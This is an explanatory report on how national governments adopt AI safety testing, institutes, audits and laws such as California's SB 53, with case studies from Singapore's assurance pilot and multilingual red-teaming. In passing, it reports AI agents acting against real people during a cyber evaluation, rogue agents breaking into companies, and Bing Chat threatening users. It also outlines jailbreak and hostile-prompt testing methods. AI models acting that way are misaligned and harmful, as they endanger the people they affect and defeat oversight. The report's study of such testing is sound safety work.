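# How national governments come to adopt AI safety testing and assurance

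## What is being proposed, and what it means for a government to adopt it

AI safety testing means giving an artificial intelligence system structured tasks to find out whether it could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Each such test is called a safety evaluation. Assurance is the broader task of showing, with evidence that others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most of the recent debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

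These companies did most of the early testing themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Researchers, campaigners, officials and the companies have since proposed many remedies. Some have become funded institutes, agreements or laws, and others have not been adopted.

Many proposals for testing AI sound alike, but a government could end up with very different systems depending on which it adopted. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, suggest asking of any proposal why, what, who and how it would govern, and the "who" often matters most. Under OpenAI's proposal of October 2023, its own developers and a few outside partners test its models. Under *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups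 published two months earlier, independent auditors have full access to a system and its data, and their audits are made public.

### The main kinds of proposal

A capability test measures what a system can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built a simulated company network and tested whether AI models could take it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The Decoder, in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, later reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Each result applies only to the version tested, so a government that wants to write such a test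 into a rule has to decide what happens when the developer changes the model.

In red teaming, people with expert knowledge play the adversary. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways of doing it. The expert can split a particular crime into well-defined steps and see how much the model helps with each, or start from an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. Red teaming gives a fuller picture than automatic scoring, but it takes so much labour that testers usually try each scenario only once. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet search.

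A third-party audit is a check of a developer's systems or safety practices by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer. In an accord with President Trump in September 2026, leading US companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Independence is hard to achieve. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator who depends on AI companies for income has a reason to give them favourable results.

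Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker shows, before selling a product, that it meets the law's requirements. The European Union requires it for pacemakers, for example. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends it to AI for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. The maker carries out the assessment itself for most of these uses, but an outside body may have to do it for a few, such as some face-recognition systems. Companies can make the assessment easier by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. When a company follows one, the authorities presume that it complies with the EU law the standard covers.

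A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice take over a company network, and support the claim with the model's failed attempts on a simulated network and a record of how hard the testers tried. If the model completes the simulation, as Mythos Preview did, that argument fails, and the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop a novice from using the ability.

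Tests supply much of the evidence for audits and safety cases, but they show only what the testers managed to get a model to do. A user who writes better prompts, adds software tools or trains the model further may get it to do more. Partly for this reason, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify any system as safe.

### What an AI safety institute is

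An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, usually without the power to regulate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan set up in 2023 and 2024. All three were technical institutions inside government, responsible for the safety of advanced systems but not for AI policy in general. Their work centred on safety evaluations, which supported their three functions of research, standards and international cooperation.

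The institutes differed widely in what they could do. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute planned to adopt tests that others had developed and ruled out doing its own research and development. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

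Unlike a regulator, these institutes cannot demand information, forbid a sale or impose a fine. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, evaluates general-purpose models as an institute does but also regulates the AI market across the Union. Araujo and colleagues see some advantage in lacking regulatory powers, because without them the institutes stayed small and quick and avoided some political fights. Government status probably still helped the institutes get access to models, because companies knew they might be compelled if they refused. Critics worry about the institutes' closeness to the industry and their overlap with existing standards bodies.

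Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Fit to a setting, and academic standing

Context-specific testing has two senses. In one, the test is designed for a particular use. A chatbot that passes a general medical examination may still mislead hospital patients who describe their symptoms badly, and only a test with such patients, or good imitations of them, would reveal this. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the agent made the right booking, but a serious mistake can go unseen unless the tester looks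 at every step.

In the other sense, the test fits a particular country's languages, laws and threats. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to let anyone download it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it significantly below the most recent frontier models at developing attacks and at taking over a simulated company network, the same one the British institute had used on Mythos Preview. The exercise was national in this sense because the worry behind it was a foreign model that any attacker would soon be able to run.

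Academic standing is the authority that a proposal draws from its authors' reputation, peer review and expert consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* is one of the purest examples in the field. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its advisory panel has representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. Its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) synthesises existing research without endorsing any policy, and it is deliberately not tailored to any particular country.

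A test that a government runs can have both qualities. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these need very sensitive knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues agree that private firms cannot work with the most sensitive material in some areas, but they warn against overstating the point, because much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. The state bodies that run tests have also gained scientific standing. Araujo and colleagues note that the American institute hired Paul Christiano and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, both prominent AI safety researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*, and its staff help run the secretariat of Bengio's report.

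When a minister acts on such an institute's findings, an observer therefore cannot easily tell whether the test's local fit or the testers' reputation persuaded the minister. Cases in which a government had only one of the two are more informative.

### Five degrees of adoption

"Adopted" can describe anything from mentioning a proposal in a speech to fining those who don't comply with it. The degree of adoption is how far a government has taken a proposal, and each degree needs its own evidence.

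| Degree | Evidence that a government has reached it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | A signed declaration, strategy or ministerial statement that backs the proposal | A minister's general concern about AI |
| Funded and staffed | Money in a budget and people in post | An announced sum with no working body |
| Practised by agreement | Signed agreements with developers, and finished tests | Agreements that lead to no tests |
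| Required by law | Binding text in force that obliges someone to test or to submit to testing | A bill, or a voluntary framework |
| Enforced | Inspections, orders, fines or products off the market | A legal duty that nobody checks |

Canada's experience in 2024 shows why the second row requires people as well as money. The government had promised C$50 million for an institute, but that autumn Araujo and colleagues could find no public news of its progress.

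The best evidence of testing by agreement comes from the United States. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the underlying models can do. However, CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

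Agreements can also break down. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. The White House had reportedly asked the companies to hold the models back until an American review. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

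Legal duties to test frontier models are rarer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. In the United States, California has passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, which is narrower than an earlier bill, SB 1047, but a state law does not count as national adoption.

Governments need not go through the degrees of adoption in order. In the EU, the law came first and the AI Office followed. Governments can also slip back, so any statement about how far a country has gone needs a date. The Associated Press reported that by November 2026 the American centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

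### One proposal through the policy process

Policy scholars commonly divide the life of a proposal into four stages: it gets onto the agenda, officials draft it, someone with authority decides on it, and agencies carry it out. Pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body tests a model before the public can use it, went through all four in the United States in 2026.

A proposal is on the agenda when officials treat it as something they must act on. It often gets there through a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or near miss that draws official attention to a problem. If a ready solution and political will are present at the same time, this opens a policy window, a short period when change is possible. In early May, according to reports in Tom's Hardware, Mythos prompted the administration to consider a compulsory review of models before release.

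Drafting a policy settles questions that a slogan leaves open, such as which dangers the tests cover and whether companies may refuse them. The US decision came in stages. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a testing framework only in early August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies. The framework was voluntary and concerned hacking. The compulsory element had been dropped between May and August.

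Outsiders lose sight of many proposals once governments start carrying them out, and here that happened quickly. In September the White House had still not released its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders cannot compare what the testers do with what the government decided.

Time is also a difficulty at this stage. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. The lightest tier is fully automated and takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. Tests with full expert red teaming, and sometimes uplift studies, take several weeks more. If a developer hands over a model ten days before launch, the testers can do little beyond the lightest tier, even if the agreement allows more. Testing can also go wrong. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had acted against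 real people during one of its cyber evaluations, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

There are five competing explanations for why some proposals get through these stages and others stall. The first is that governments act when recognised scientific authorities agree about a danger and how to measure it. The second is that officials respond to tests run where the AI is used, whose results bear on decisions they already have to make. The third is that shocks and political openings let through whatever proposal happens to be ready. The fourth is that governments get as much testing as the companies that own the models will allow. The fifth is that countries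 extend their existing laws and agencies, and take up the proposals that these can absorb.

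## The view that scientific authority persuades governments

Few ministers can judge for themselves whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A fairly small number of researchers can, and many of them work for the companies that build the models. According to this view, officials handle the problem as they handle drug safety or climate change, by finding experts whom other experts trust and following their advice. Progress on a testing proposal therefore depends on whether credible researchers agree on it.

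On this view, scientific authority can persuade governments even if ministers don't read scientific papers. Legislative staff need something to cite, and a governor whose decision will annoy either the industry or its critics needs a reason that both sides respect. If the view is right, laws should resemble the expert advice that came before them, and the parts the experts backed most firmly should survive the bargaining over the text.

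### The International AI Safety Report

Officials rarely rely on single studies. Someone has to decide whether each piece of evidence is credible (certification) and then combine pieces that may conflict (synthesis). In health policy, a formal system called GRADE rates how far decision-makers can trust a body of evidence. Other fields use peer review as a rough substitute. AI safety has no settled equivalent. Models change faster than journals publish, and developers produce much of the evidence about what their own models can do.

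The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is the main attempt to fill this gap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) by Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The first edition, published in January 2025, did not treat peer review as sufficient and relied on its writers' judgement of a source's originality, its influence, and its openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Readers therefore have to trust the writers, so it matters who they are and who can overrule them.

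*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how its second edition was produced. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to the panel of government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The panel may give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report's writers therefore have more freedom, but governments have committed themselves to less.

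The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. It does not recommend policies. The United Nations has since set up its own scientific panel, co-chaired by Bengio, and the panel's first report in 2026 also made no policy recommendations. According to Mila, the panel left them out to keep its work from becoming politicised.

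Governments have used the International AI Safety Report mostly as a reference. Narayan, the British AI minister, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. Vaishnaw highlighted model evaluations and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources put a summary on its website and named the Australian contributors. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute joined Bengio to discuss the report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

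At most, these governments endorsed a set of findings, since there was no proposal to adopt. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, and it is not on the list of countries on the panel. It is unclear whether it disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements. Three months later CAISI announced its new testing agreements, so a government can take up testing without endorsing the scientific consensus.

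### California's first bill and the expert group

California is a better test of the view because its government asked experts for principles and then passed a law on the same subject. It is only a state, but many of the leading developers are headquartered there.

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training a model and be able to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee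 developers.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", that is, by evidence about where the technology was heading. He asked three scholars to supply that evidence: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

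Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished the report in June. They took their account of AI's abilities and risks directly from the first International AI Safety Report. They argued that predictions can count as evidence when the worst harms have not happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They accepted simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm.

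Three of the comparisons carry most of the argument:

- **The early internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's self-copying program got into 5–10% of all connected machines within a day, yet the weaknesses it exposed remained as the network grew into a commercial one.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain.
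- **Oil.** ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, and the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that safety needs to be designed in early, and that a government needs both the information companies hold and an independent party to check it. They summed this up as "trust but verify". They argued that outside evaluators have advantages over a developer's own staff and contractors because they number in the thousands, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial tie to the company.

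The group took no position on any bill, but MultiState found the principles in its draft surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047. This counts in favour of the scientific-authority view, because Newsom had chosen the experts, including a known opponent of SB 1047, and they still told him that the state had grounds to act.

### What the law took from the experts

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before the group had finished. Later amendments in the Assembly added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The analysis also reproduces a letter in which the bill's sponsors match each passage they quote from the California report to a clause of the bill. The California Legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that the group had recommended "sound principles".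 Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The table sets the experts' main recommendations beside the text that became law.

| What the experts recommended | What SB 53 provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their risks and safety measures | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Taken up |
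| Developers should disclose tests before release, and say how much access and independence outside testers had | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved | Partly taken up |
| Independent parties should assess risks | Developers must describe how they use third parties, but need not use any | Mostly dropped |
| Independent researchers should have legal protection when they test models in good faith | Nothing | Dropped |
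| Developers should have to report harmful incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Taken up |
| Lawmakers should consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers as well as crimes, and consider covering contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks have protection, including for reports of catastrophic danger; contractors do not | Partly taken up |
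| Thresholds should be easy to change, and should not rest on computing power alone | Thresholds combine computing power and revenue; a state department can only recommend changes | Partly taken up |

The third-party audit requirement is the most telling case. In July 2025 the Assembly committee added a requirement for annual audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Its staff described this as carrying out the group's recommendation. By 11 September the requirement had been removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and ended the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

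The experts did not change their advice between July and September, so their authority cannot explain why legislators dropped compulsory annual audits but kept incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party assessment essential, but they had not explicitly asked for compulsory annual audits. They had also recorded comments that outside evaluation was immature and lacked agreed standards. Legislators could therefore accept the general principle and drop the audits without contradicting any sentence of the advice.

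The revenue threshold also departed from scientific advice. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against using ordinary measures of company size to decide who is covered, because small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The committee nevertheless added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to spare start-ups, and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Developers below that line still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but they do not have to publish a safety framework.

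The expert report probably explains much of SB 53's content and why it became law so soon after the veto of SB 1047, but other causes also contributed. SB 53 required far less of developers than SB 1047 had. Senator Wiener's office presented it as putting into law safety practices that several companies already followed voluntarily, and Anthropic supported it.

The case also does not separate the influence of academic standing from that of local fit. The scholars had strong academic standing, but they were also a Californian commission answering their own governor's question with the state's powers in mind. The International AI Safety Report had a wider consensus behind it, yet it reached Californian law mainly through these scholars. The committee's staff quoted the report's "evidence dilemma" in July 2025 to frame the debate, but relied on the state's own experts for the duties themselves.

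### Whether demands for evidence delay action

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits for scientific authority may wait too long, and they count Newsom's veto among their examples. They object to setting the standard of proof so high that nobody may act, not to evidence itself. They think this standard favours the industry because the available evidence is skewed.

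Evidence about AI's risks is limited partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth. The industry also does much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

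Casper and colleagues print three statements that are hard to tell apart once the subject is removed, and invite readers to guess the source of each. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024, members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

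The parallel has limits. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' private research supported the link. The first International AI Safety Report, by contrast, recorded disagreement among experts about how fast AI would advance and how soon its most serious risks might arrive. Bommasani and colleagues, who also use the tobacco and oil cases, say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. The history shows that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that Newsom's was one. His call came with a commission and led to a law within a year, although the law was weaker than the bill it replaced.

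A deeper problem for the scientific-authority view is that researchers can agree on a summary of the facts and still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it acts. In a 2024 article, lead author Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, and his colleagues argued that policies which commit a government heavily should rest on a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise the article and say that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties it did not disclose. Yet Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. How much proof to require is partly a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Scientific standing doesn't settle that judgement, and an official can find respected researchers on either side.

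Casper and colleagues offer a way around the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. Process regulation governs how they go about it, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does. Thin evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt rules that make companies test, document and report sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

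A February 2025 comparison covered seven jurisdictions and 15 AI safety measures, from registering models to reporting incidents. The EU had fully adopted nine. Britain and Canada had each fully adopted one, an AI safety institute. None of the seven fully required independent third-party risk assessments.

Developers might complain that reporting rules are a burden, but the largest have already promised to do much of what the rules would require voluntarily. Some may also fear that these rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

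The critics and the Californian experts largely agree on this point. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended policies that generate evidence, and Brookings, a US think tank, describes SB 53 as such a policy, requiring transparency first to build a basis for later regulation. The remaining difficulty is who produces the evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers routinely advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may surface in court. They also warn that voluntary disclosure can mislead by showing only what makes the company look good.

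SB 53 partly addresses this by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But developers may redact trade secrets, and they give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of models they use only internally. Without the audits, nobody outside the company has to check what is left out. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an annual, anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which will be the first official evidence from the law.

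## The view that testing in the place of use persuades governments

The International AI Safety Report and the Californian experts dealt with frontier models in general, but most officials face narrower decisions, such as whether a public hospital may use an AI tool to summarise patients' records. The view that testing in the place of use persuades governments starts from such decisions. If testers try the tool on that hospital's records, in its patients' languages, and look for the mistakes its doctors fear most, the official can act on what they find. A benchmark, a standard set of questions with agreed answers, may show that the underlying model is good in general without showing how well the tool would work in this hospital.

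The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches data and AI, argued in *Safety first?* (2024) that the UK's AI Safety Institute was not providing appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to work with each sector's regulator on tests for particular uses, and legal powers to replace voluntary testing. *Under the radar?* (2024), its longer follow-up study, examined how people test foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build applications. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, one recommendation was to design tests around the needs of particular regulators, such as healthcare tests for healthcare regulators. Such regulators have staff who can interpret the results and often have the power to act on them. Andrew Strait, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director, also warned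 policymakers against basing decisions on tests alone.

Britain did not follow this advice very far. In autumn 2026 its institute still needed developers' agreement to test their models. In May of that year the Ada Lovelace Institute found limited evidence that current assurance methods work in the British public sector, and heavy reliance on self-assessment, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). Singapore, whose government organised tests of real applications itself, supports the view much better.

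### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) both regulates and promotes the technology industry. It had been building testing tools for some time, including AI Verify, which helps companies check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust. According to Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA launches experimental AI platform to reveal cultural gaps in current landscape*, IMDA also opened an early "sandbox", where companies could try out tests together, to find gaps in the testing of particular industries and cultures.

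In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation argued that most testing research concerned the safety of models, while hospitals, banks and airports needed to know whether whole applications were reliable. A safe model is not enough because an error that hardly matters on a staff helpdesk may be intolerable in a clinic, and because an application also connects the model to databases, filters and other software, any of which can fail. The foundation presented the pilot as a way to learn from practitioners rather than as new academic research, so the pilot is fairly close to a case of local fit without academic standing.

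The pilot paired 17 organisations that used or sold AI applications, in ten industries, with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. Some pairs formed on their own, and the foundation matched the others. The tester could not have built or deployed the application. The pair had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it. The application had to be in use or being prepared for use.

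Each deployer first named the risks that worried it most, usually wrong or incomplete answers, breaches of industry rules, and harmful content. The tester then chose a measurement, assembled test cases and decided how to grade the answers. Almost every tester used a second language model as the grader, and most checked its grades against those of human experts. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours on the work over two to four weeks, and most used a few hundred test cases.

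Finding realistic test cases was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 deployers. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. The firm AIDX, which tested a public health chatbot, concluded that fixed test sets were inadequate for real applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). Testing firms have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they sell tailor-made tests, but several of the pilot's cases give it some support.

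Fourtitude.ai built a customer-service chatbot for utilities and government agencies, and worried that a model trained overseas would not know Malaysian laws and customs on race and religion. It supplied 68 test prompts, and AIDX used ten attack methods to produce 680 hostile versions of them. The two firms found it hard to define success, since a chatbot that refuses every question about religion is safe but not very useful. The right balance depends on a country's norms and legal precedents, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025). The published chart of results is a disguised version of the real one.

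The strongest evidence that results from model tests do not carry over to the systems built on them comes from an assistant for money laundering investigators. The testing firm Resaro reported in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the subject matter and how the system around it phrased its instructions, so a buyer could not have predicted the result from the model's score alone.

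Another case showed that a government would need to set a pass mark before it could turn such tests into legal requirements. The Paris firm PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Changi Airport, and measured the average number of steps needed to get an unwanted reply. The industry has no accepted threshold at which a public chatbot counts as robust enough, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), so the airport's operator relied on its own expectations.

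### From risk to result at Changi General Hospital

The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes an application built by Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. The application reads reports of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) and laboratory reports on the tissue. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and uses US medical guidelines to recommend when the patient should have another examination.

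The hospital feared that the application would misread facts or depart from the guidelines, which could harm patients and expose the hospital to legal claims. It also wanted to know whether it could rely on the automatic score it already used to check the summaries. A general score for summaries may weight every fact equally, although a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

The testing firm SoftServe took about 100 anonymised past reports for which the hospital's experts had recorded the correct answers. In Test A it checked the eight facts the application extracted against the experts' answers, and in Test B it checked the application's recommendation against theirs. It also wrote the guidelines out as a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts. SoftServe could therefore grade the answers with fixed rules instead of a second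 language model. The work took about 30 hours.

The accuracy scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe disclosed some findings. The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because several facts can lead to the same recommendation. For example, if a patient has many polyps and one is large, the application might misread the size and still recommend the right date because of the number of polyps. Testers who looked only at the final answer would have missed the mistake, which could produce the wrong date for another patient. In other cases the reason for a recommendation was unclear.

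SoftServe also found that its own test program did not cover some unusual cases and that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. It suggested that the application quote the source text for each fact so that doctors could check it quickly. Unlike a benchmark score, advice like this could help the hospital improve its application. The hospital later had a second application tested, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Outsiders still don't know how often the first application was wrong.

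### Testing in a country's own languages

A model's safeguards may also work less well in some languages than in others. In November 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI tests, brought 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore. They looked for cultural bias in four language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and one of Meta's Llama models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first agreed which stereotypes mattered most in each country. They then wrote the kind of request an ordinary user might make, once in English and once in a regional language, and flagged the replies they thought biased. Trained annotators then decided which of the flagged replies were biased.

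One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model named the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names and see that the crimes match ethnic stereotypes, but a tester in another country might notice nothing wrong.

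The annotators upheld 408 of the 829 replies flagged in English (49.2%) and 927 of the 1,380 flagged in regional languages (67.2%). These figures exclude replies that nobody flagged, so they do not show how often the models are biased. IMDA, which treats the results as indicative, acknowledges that the participants' fluency in their own languages may explain part of the gap. Different people also graded the English and the regional replies.

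*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a more controlled comparison with a similar result. Researchers gave the same 75 harmful requests in six languages to a small Llama model that Meta released in 2024. The model gave no unsafe replies in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The researchers tested only this model, and software did the translating and grading. Even so, a government that had seen only the English results could have concluded that the model's safeguards were complete.

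Several countries' institutes have tried to fill this gap together. In a joint exercise they reported in February 2025, they tested models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, according to *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) names the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The organisers, with the participants' help, translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (talking a model out of its safeguards). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages. Both people and a language model graded the replies, so that the institutes could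 see how far to trust automated grading outside English.

The exercise gave the institutes a common method but did not oblige any government to use it. It was the second of three joint exercises. The third, on AI agents, took place in July 2025 without the United States, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one. IMDA noted that India's national AI programme was considering a red-teaming exercise of its own.

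### What Singapore adopted

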